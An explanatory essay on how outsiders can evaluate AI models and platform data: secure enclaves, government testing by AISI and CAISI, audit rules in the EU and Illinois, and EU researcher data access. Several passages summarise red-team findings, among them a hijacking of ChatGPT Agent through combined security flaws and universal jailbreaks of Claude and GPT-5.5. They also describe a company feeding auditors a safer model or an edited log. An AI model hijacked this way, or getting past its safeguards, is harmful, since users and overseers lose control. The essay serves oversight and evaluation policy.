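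OpenMined tested a secure enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that both sides used public substitutes for their confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. Both sides reviewed and signed the evaluation code, the enclave ran it, and the researcher who had started the test received the result.

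The whole procedure took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, on a joint call about a toy example. With real secrets, lawyers and security staff would presumably need far longer. The trial also let the evaluator see the model's architecture, which a company would not accept for its best models.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, running a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides held real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the purpose to keeping exam questions from a student. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve held by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking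 group. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a difficulty that the 2024 trial avoided. Each side is supposed to inspect all the code before it runs, but the code may contain trade secrets. The report proposes letting a company black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then doesn't need to know what the hidden code does, because that code can't leak the prompts.

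In the pilot, this was only partly possible. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that Google found too laborious to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not have all of the code inspected or checked against the list. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. Enclaves should protect data even from the cloud provider, as long as it doesn't collude with the chip maker. But here the cloud provider was also the company that was not supposed to see the prompts, and nobody outside it could check part of the code. AVERI had much better protection than an ordinary API would have given it, but the arrangement depended on Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

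Larger models will be harder to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while the biggest models need many connected ones. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model's design.

The method also protects black-box tests without making them more informative. AVERI learned how the model answered but not why. In principle, an enclave could run white-box tests too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor could record a model's activations and steer its behaviour without taking the weights away. That would address the companies' main objection to white-box access, if they trusted the enclave with their most valuable models.

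### What the researcher can't check

An enclave's fingerprint proves which program ran, but not that the company supplied the right data. A company could load a safer model than the one it sells, or a log with the worst entries missing, and the program would analyse it as usual. Beers and Toner mention both possibilities and describe protection against them as future work. Every clean room has the same weakness, and supplying the wrong data by mistake can do as much damage as doing it deliberately.

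*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) measured how many posts were missing from Instagram's and TikTok's research tools. The researchers set up one test account on each platform and recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to the accounts around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. Through the research tools, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

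Most of the Instagram gap arose because, for much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. That excluded 49% of what the test account had seen. The current minimum of 100 followers would exclude about 2.5%, so Meta has fixed most of this problem, although researchers still can't retrieve Stories, which disappear after a day.

On TikTok, much of the loss seems to come from posts that were no longer on the platform. By early March 2025, 23% of the recorded videos and 46% of the political ones were unavailable. Some of the unavailable videos had already been played more than a million times. Researchers in the clean room see only what is still available, so they might not be able to distinguish a platform that quickly removed the worst videos from one that never had any, even if millions of people had watched those videos before they were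 removed.

Two accounts that mostly followed politics can't represent a whole platform, and the exact percentages would differ for other users. Some of the gaps also have a good reason, since people who delete a post may not want it to stay in a research archive. A company could respect that and still publish how many posts it removed, why, and how many views they had.

Bekavac and Mayer also found that researchers could see only 17% of the data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser with each post, and 42% of Instagram's. Many of the missing fields may be technical clutter, but some have names that suggest fact-checking labels or reduced distribution. Without those fields, a researcher can't tell whether the platform tried to limit a post's spread.

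### The missing half of Facebook's users

The most instructive failure involved Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook's data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had recently been caught using data on tens of millions of Facebook users obtained through an academic's app, so privacy and independence were both sensitive subjects. The founders tried hard to get the arrangements right. Academics would choose the research projects, foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would have no right to approve the findings.

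Facebook took until February 2020 to release the main dataset, largely because of privacy concerns. It covered about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had viewed, clicked and shared each one. Facebook protected the counts with differential privacy and, for American users, broke them down by political leaning.

In September 2021, The New York Times reported that the data Facebook had given researchers left out about half of its US users. Those users were missing because Facebook could not infer their political leaning from their activity. Facebook called the omission a technical error, apologised to the researchers and said it would correct the data. By then academics had spent many months on studies that relied on it.

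The missing half differed systematically from the half that remained, so researchers could not correct the data by doubling the numbers. If politically engaged users viewed 20 false stories for every 1,000 links and everyone else viewed four, the true average would be 12, assuming both groups saw equally many links. A misinformation study based only on the engaged users would report 20, exaggerating the problem by two thirds. A larger sample from the same dataset would make that figure look more certain without correcting it.

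Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by noticing that the dataset's numbers didn't agree with those in a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. He could compare them only because the report, which Facebook had released for an unrelated purpose, happened to overlap with the dataset.

The usual spot check would not have worked. A researcher who collects 1,000 representative posts and finds all of them in a dataset can be fairly sure that very few posts are missing. But Facebook's dataset listed the web addresses and left people out of the counts beside them. A volunteer couldn't have checked whether the dataset included her own clicks either, because differential privacy is designed to stop anyone from finding that out.

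Checks of this kind therefore need the company's help. The easiest is for the company to publish overall totals from a different internal system, such as the number of users and views that a dataset should cover. Researchers could then add up the counts in the dataset and see whether they roughly match, since noise of the size in the earlier example would be tiny compared with a total in the millions. This check would have exposed an error as large as Facebook's almost at once.

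To trace individual posts, researchers need identifiers that match those on the platform. TikTok provides these, but Meta's library replaces them with new ones to protect privacy, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match Instagram posts by automated searches and, in doubtful cases, by hand. Neither company explains why a particular post is missing. A simple code for "deleted by the user" or "too few followers" would let researchers separate ordinary gaps from errors.

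Comparing a research dataset with published totals won't reveal a problem if the company falsified both or the same mistake affected both. To detect these problems, someone independent has to pick events at random from the original logs and trace each one to the research dataset. A company can also publish a cryptographic hash of its logs as it records them, which would expose later changes but not anything it left out from the start.

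Tracing the logs would expose private data, so not every researcher can be allowed to do it. An embedded evaluator or an outside body with legal powers could. In September 2026, the British taskforce Boutopoulou works for recommended such a body, an independent intermediary between platforms and researchers. She expects it to take time to build, because the government still has to settle its funding, technical design and relationship with the platforms. Those decisions will determine whether the intermediary can inspect the platforms' original records or has to accept datasets the platforms prepare.

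## Government institutes and required audits

Britain has had a public body that tests AI models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Companies give both institutes access voluntarily. A newer approach is to require companies to hire an outside auditor, as Illinois will from 2028.

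### A government test from agreement to publication

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the company. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as research, and any improvements companies make in response are voluntary. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the detailed terms.

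The company then supplies the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Experts on AI and national security from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

Private evaluators can't get classified expertise from a company, however much access it gives them. Suppose a model explains how to get past a difficulty in making a nerve agent. A private evaluator can check whether the chemistry is correct. A government specialist may also know from secret work whether that difficulty is what usually stops people, which matters more for judging the danger. But she may not be able to explain her reasoning to the company, so it has to act on a warning it can't fully check.

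The institute reports its findings to the company first, so the company can fix problems before attackers learn of them. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

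What the public learns varies a great deal. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published reports on two models they had tested together before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. The American team found that o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. They also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, and most got past its built-in safeguards. The reports could have helped people decide whether to use the models, but they came out about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

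By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement gives this number but not the models' names or results. Some secrecy is reasonable where weapons are concerned, but it also lets a company say that the government tested its model even though outsiders don't know how the model performed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

AISI's findings on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, became public and started an argument about what government testing can achieve. AISI judged the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI offered a version to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past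 the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. AISI was unable to verify the fix in that version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. He objected that a private company alone decided whether the safeguards were good enough. He did not claim the model was dangerous, and he noted that OpenAI also monitors users' requests and bans suspicious accounts.

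A retest would have told the public more, but it might not have changed the release. AISI also kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI still released it. A law against releasing any model with a jailbreak would probably stop all releases. An institute with real authority over releases would need a standard fixed in advance, such as how many hours of expert attack a safeguard must withstand. A more modest rule would require the company to let the institute test the final version and publish the result before release. That would have closed the gap in the GPT-5.5 case without making AISI responsible for the decision.

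### When access becomes a national security matter

An order from President Biden required some developers to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that brought back government review before release, this time as a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

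Outsiders can't find out which models the order covers, because the threshold is classified. They also can't find out how the government judges those models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had reviewed its vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it.

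Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without the company's consent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, cut off every customer because that was the simplest way to comply. The government cited national security, and the two sides disagreed about a jailbreak that the government thought adversaries might exploit.

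The US government can stop an AI model, so the common complaint that a company can ignore a government test and release its model anyway is only partly true in the United States. But the government used export controls to do this, rather than a finding by CAISI under published criteria. An order barring foreign nationals from using a model would also shut out most British testers and many academics at American universities, even if they had good reasons to study it.

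RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a small group of officials and companies increasingly decides who may use and examine these models, as a matter of national security and outside public debate. The essay does not object to government access, but it contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published law when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a model and evaluate it. RUSI also notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This trade-off between enforcement power and access may be the hardest one in designing a government institute. AISI can't punish a company for what it finds, which probably makes companies more willing to give it access.

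Government institutes don't need the companies' money, so their staff can keep working on a question after a company has lost interest in paying for it. Companies also find it harder to turn away a government than a small non-profit. But the institutes depend on politicians. In 2025 both dropped "safety" from their names, and CAISI's mandate moved towards national security. Harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots have little place in that mandate, so a psychologist on OpenAI's well-being council can't expect CAISI to supply the data she lacks. Transformer relays a report that the Commerce Department had arranged for Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then reversed the decision while he was joining.

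The government also buys from AI companies, and RUSI points out that giving officials early access can help a company win contracts. RUSI also notes that the Trump administration has favoured taking shares in AI companies. An institute whose government owned part of a developer would have a conflict of interest similar to the one critics see in privately paid auditors.

Academics gain little directly from governments' access. They can read the published results and reuse the methods, and AISI has released its testing software publicly. But they can't repeat a test on a model that only the institute received. Their clearest route to access is in the EU, where the AI Office may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The office would still choose the question, whereas researchers design their own requests for platform data, which a national authority called the Digital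 Services Coordinator passes on.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among the signatories.

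The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would then evaluate the reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

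The commitments had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees AI policy for the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the safety controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then.

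The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards for them to check. That could be useful if a company lets its auditor criticise the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing. The task force also has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't penalise a company that misses a deadline.

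Critics interviewed by Rugaber and colleagues doubted that self-policing would be enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Supporters can reply that the Accord itself suggests it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Legislators would have a tested model to copy if the first audits go well, but would learn much less if the companies hire undemanding auditors and keep the results to themselves.

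### The outside evaluators clause in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks, meaning harms large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gives the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

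Under that chapter, a company must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model itself. It may skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model that has already gone through the process. It may also skip them if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

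Both exceptions are practical, because evaluators are scarce and repeating a full assessment for every small update would waste their time. But the company itself compares the new model with the earlier one, and it sets the terms that evaluators may reject. If it offers only a week of access and no version with reduced safeguards, a careful evaluator may refuse, as Apollo Research did when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The requirement of "appropriate" access is vague, which makes it harder to say who is at fault when this happens. The AI Office's own power to evaluate models is the main protection against companies overusing the exceptions.

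### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require an independent audit of frontier AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

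The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, such a developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act and whether its internal controls for compliance work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

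McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the results, and that the company must give them the materials they need. That duty is a large change from the embedded assessments at OpenAI, where the company decides on each request for more access. Disputes about what an auditor needs are still likely, and only the state's attorney general can sue a company over them.

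An auditor can find that a company has complied without finding that its models are safe. Each developer writes its own safety framework, setting the thresholds for dangerous abilities and describing how it responds to them, so a company could follow a lax framework perfectly. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* limits this by listing what the framework must address, including using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and reviewing the safety assessments before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally. Covering internal use is valuable because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

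The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not meet that definition. The computing threshold could also become a weakness if developers learn to build very capable models with fewer operations.

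Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. A thorough audit could easily cost more than the first penalty, so companies will probably comply mainly to avoid the publicity and the lawsuit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), some of the other requirements start on 1 January 2027, before the audit requirement does.

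California's law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. New York's law has similar transparency and incident-reporting requirements and also does not require an audit. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
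|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act's duties are binding | Binding on large developers |
| What the outsider examines | Whether the company's safety controls work | The model's systemic risks | Compliance with the Act, and the controls for it |
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
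| Who or what escapes | Companies that did not sign | Models similar to ones already assessed; companies that find no qualified evaluator | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less; models at or below 10^26 operations |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### How much confidence an audit can give

Independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion. The access levels AL1 to AL3 instead describe what an evaluator receives.

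At AAL-1, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors assume even less. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important.

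Auditors need more access at higher levels, where they aim to provide more confidence. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and accept the company's figures for how many agents it covers. At AAL-2, she could also check those figures against the logs and interview the staff who review the monitor's alarms. To reach AAL-4, she would also have to establish that no agents were missing from the logs, perhaps by comparing them with independent records of what the company's chips were doing.

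Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, partly because outsiders can't easily check the company's own records, which is also a problem with clean rooms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly, but auditors would then have to catch the AI's mistakes, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found hard.

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators some of what AAL-2 requires, including internal records and, in some cases, conversations with staff. None of the three audit schemes sets an assurance level. Illinois asks auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which barely exist for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues want a body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.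 Without it, a company could look for the least demanding auditor who meets the law's description.

They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a new release or a serious incident. An annual audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a launch. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within about three months of GPT-5.5, so a report on one model's safeguards could be out of date long before the next report is due.

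## The European right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers choose what to study, whereas an official or auditor makes that choice in government tests and required audits. If a regulator approves the researchers' request, the company must supply the data. The article applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only to research on "systemic risks" there. The Act lists these risks as illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

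Researchers have been able to request internal data since the end of October 2025. By mid-September 2026, no regulator had approved a request.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. Paragraph 4 covers data that outsiders can't see. Researchers send those requests to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services under the DSA.

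| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a research organisation, anywhere in the world |
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| How fast | "Without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible | 80 working days for a decision, then further steps |
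| Duty to publish results | None | Yes, free of charge |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what their study needs.

The first route leaves platforms a lot of discretion. In spring 2025 the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers, 27 of whom had already used a platform's own access programme. Of those 27, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received some, and nine received none (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). These proportions are rough because the sample is small and the survey spread by word of mouth. A researcher whom a platform turns down can complain to a coordinator or the European Commission, but the Commission doesn't give opinions on single cases and acts only if it suspects a systematic breach (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency,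 *FAQs*, 2025).

On the second route, the coordinator specifies which data the platform must provide and how, so companies do not have the veto they kept in the Christchurch Call trial.

### One request, from application to delivery

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether TikTok recommends more videos about extreme diets to teenagers who have lingered on one. The team can't learn this from public posts. It needs records of what TikTok showed to individual teenagers, what they watched, and what information TikTok used to personalise their feeds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed rules and lists all three kinds of records among the data that researchers can request. It came into force on 29 October 2025.

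The team first has to find out what data TikTok holds. Every designated platform must publish a catalogue that describes its data and suggests how to share them. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. But they have to guess what those data are, which *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) compares to ordering a dish that isn't on a restaurant's menu.

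The team then applies through the Commission's online portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Besides meeting the conditions for public data, the team has to prove that each member belongs to a research organisation, show that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge. To study Instagram as well, the team would need a second application.

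It also has to explain why data from other sources would be inadequate. The team could support this with evidence that an existing tool is unreliable, such as Bekavac and Mayer's study of the posts missing from TikTok's research tools. Van de Kerkhof worries that where nobody has done such a study, applicants may have to check the quality of the platform's tools themselves before they can ask for anything better.

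The team can apply to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland, where TikTok has its EU base. The Irish authority decides either way. At the time of its survey, it was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. It encourages researchers in the EU to apply first to their home coordinator, partly to spread the work.

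If the Irish coordinator approves, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" that sets the date by which TikTok must give access, the date access ends, and the conditions under which the team will work. The coordinator publishes a summary so other researchers can see what kinds of request succeed.

TikTok can then ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It also has to propose an alternative. If TikTok says it lacks access, the coordinator considers whether it has backed up that claim and whether the problem is permanent. If TikTok says sharing the data would cause harm, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already prevent it.

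If TikTok disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can decline, or it can accept and may invite the researchers to take part. If mediation doesn't produce an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands. TikTok can go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days; it can extend this by giving reasons |
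| The platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | At most 40 working days |
| The platform gives access | By the date in the request |

Without extensions or public holidays, the steps before access add up to about 33 weeks. Van de Kerkhof's estimate of 150 working days is slightly shorter because it leaves out the time for arranging mediation. He points out that researchers on fixed-term funding might receive their data after that funding ends.

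For records about individual teenagers, the coordinator would probably require a secure processing environment, a clean room run by TikTok or a third party. The operator must document that it gives each researcher a personal login, logs who accessed what, and provides enough computing power for the project. TikTok must also supply codebooks and other documents that explain the data. It can't restrict standard analysis tools or impose deletion rules that would hinder the research unless the coordinator's request mentions them. The weeks of manual script review that KInIT reported in TikTok's existing clean room would be hard to defend here, because the coordinator must choose conditions that let the team reach its research goals.

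### The first year

In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, 103 of the 116 respondents planned to apply within a year. They expected to file 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. That is about a ninth of the number the survey respondents alone had expected to file in the first six months. Most of the applications received concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

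The respondents made their plans before the final rules existed and without having to commit to anything. They also named likely obstacles, with 58% mentioning funding, 47% the application process, and 45% the compliance requirements. Another 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Some researchers may be waiting to see how the first applicants fare.

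*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying in May that nobody had yet obtained access, though the process was improving. The law firm Matheson, which hosted a client briefing on the procedure, noted that the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to request data and that one rejection had been reported. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators had still approved no applications for internal data, according to a summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

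By the date of Weller's talk, at least 80 working days had passed since each of the 49 applications was submitted. Coordinators must therefore have refused the applications, extended their own deadlines or asked the applicants for more information. Weller described several rounds of questions before a coordinator would consider approval.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their team's application in *If at first you don't succeed*. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have helped candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for internal material such as reports of rule-breaking content and the company's guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator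 refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria.

Some of the failures were in the paperwork. The applicants worked full time at two universities but did not prove their affiliation, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. On substance, the coordinator wanted a better justification for the data and the time period, stronger proof of security, and a clearer account of what the team would publish and how it would protect people's data. Two members had taken part in a pilot project for Article 40, so inexperience alone can't explain the result. But the team applied before the Irish coordinator published its guidance, which reached its third version in December 2026.

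Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that researchers should treat an application as a legal filing by their university, prepared with help from its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer, rather than as a grant proposal. They don't blame the coordinator, and they think the high burden of proof suits such sensitive data. But that burden favours institutions that can afford expert help. In the Irish survey, 74% of respondents had access to legal or contractual support, and only 39% had access to a secure processing environment.

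The coordinator also has a reason to be slow, because a platform could challenge the first approved request in court and a careless decision might set a bad precedent for later ones. The delay still matters because the Commission must review the DSA by November 2027. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that the Commission opened a six-week period for public feedback on 4 December. People commenting on access to internal data will have little evidence beyond applications and refusals.

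### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission, not the national coordinators, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. The Commission's cases on researcher access have concerned public data because the coordinators had issued no requests for internal data by mid-September.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, and its advertising archive was opaque and unreliable (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third breach was that researchers could no longer get data independently and faced many obstacles in X's own procedure (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X had 90 working days to address the problems with researcher access and the advertising archive.

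The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and further daily penalties if the company ignores a decision. Fines under the Act now total €870 million, of which X's fine makes up about 14%. The rest were imposed on two Chinese shopping platforms, AliExpress and Temu. Fining American companies is politically risky, and PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that the decision to fine X risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech.

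In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over how they handled requests for public data. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's objections before it has decided a case. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the complaint was that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. This fits Bekavac and Mayer's measurements from the same year.

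A company can end a case without a fine by offering commitments that the European Commission then makes binding. AliExpress did so in June 2025, and its commitments included access to public data for researchers. Meta did so in November 2026, but for a different part of its case. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, and does not mention researcher access. Meta has separately added posts from smaller accounts to its Content Library, though it's hard to tell how much the Commission's pressure contributed.

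### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined the legal texts, the catalogues that platforms have published, and ten submissions to the Commission covering 15 of the 25 designated services. She argues that companies use the lack of a definition to limit the word to ready-made, anonymous, numerical datasets. Booking.com and Amazon, for example, wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative data, while X objected to giving access to any raw data.

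The law is clearest on experiments, because the delegated act lists the results of A/B tests among the data researchers can request. In these tests, a platform gives two groups of users different versions of a feature and compares what they do. The results could be very useful to the Dutch team, since TikTok may already have measured how teenagers respond when their recommendations change. However, the list is in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, so a platform could still dispute a request.

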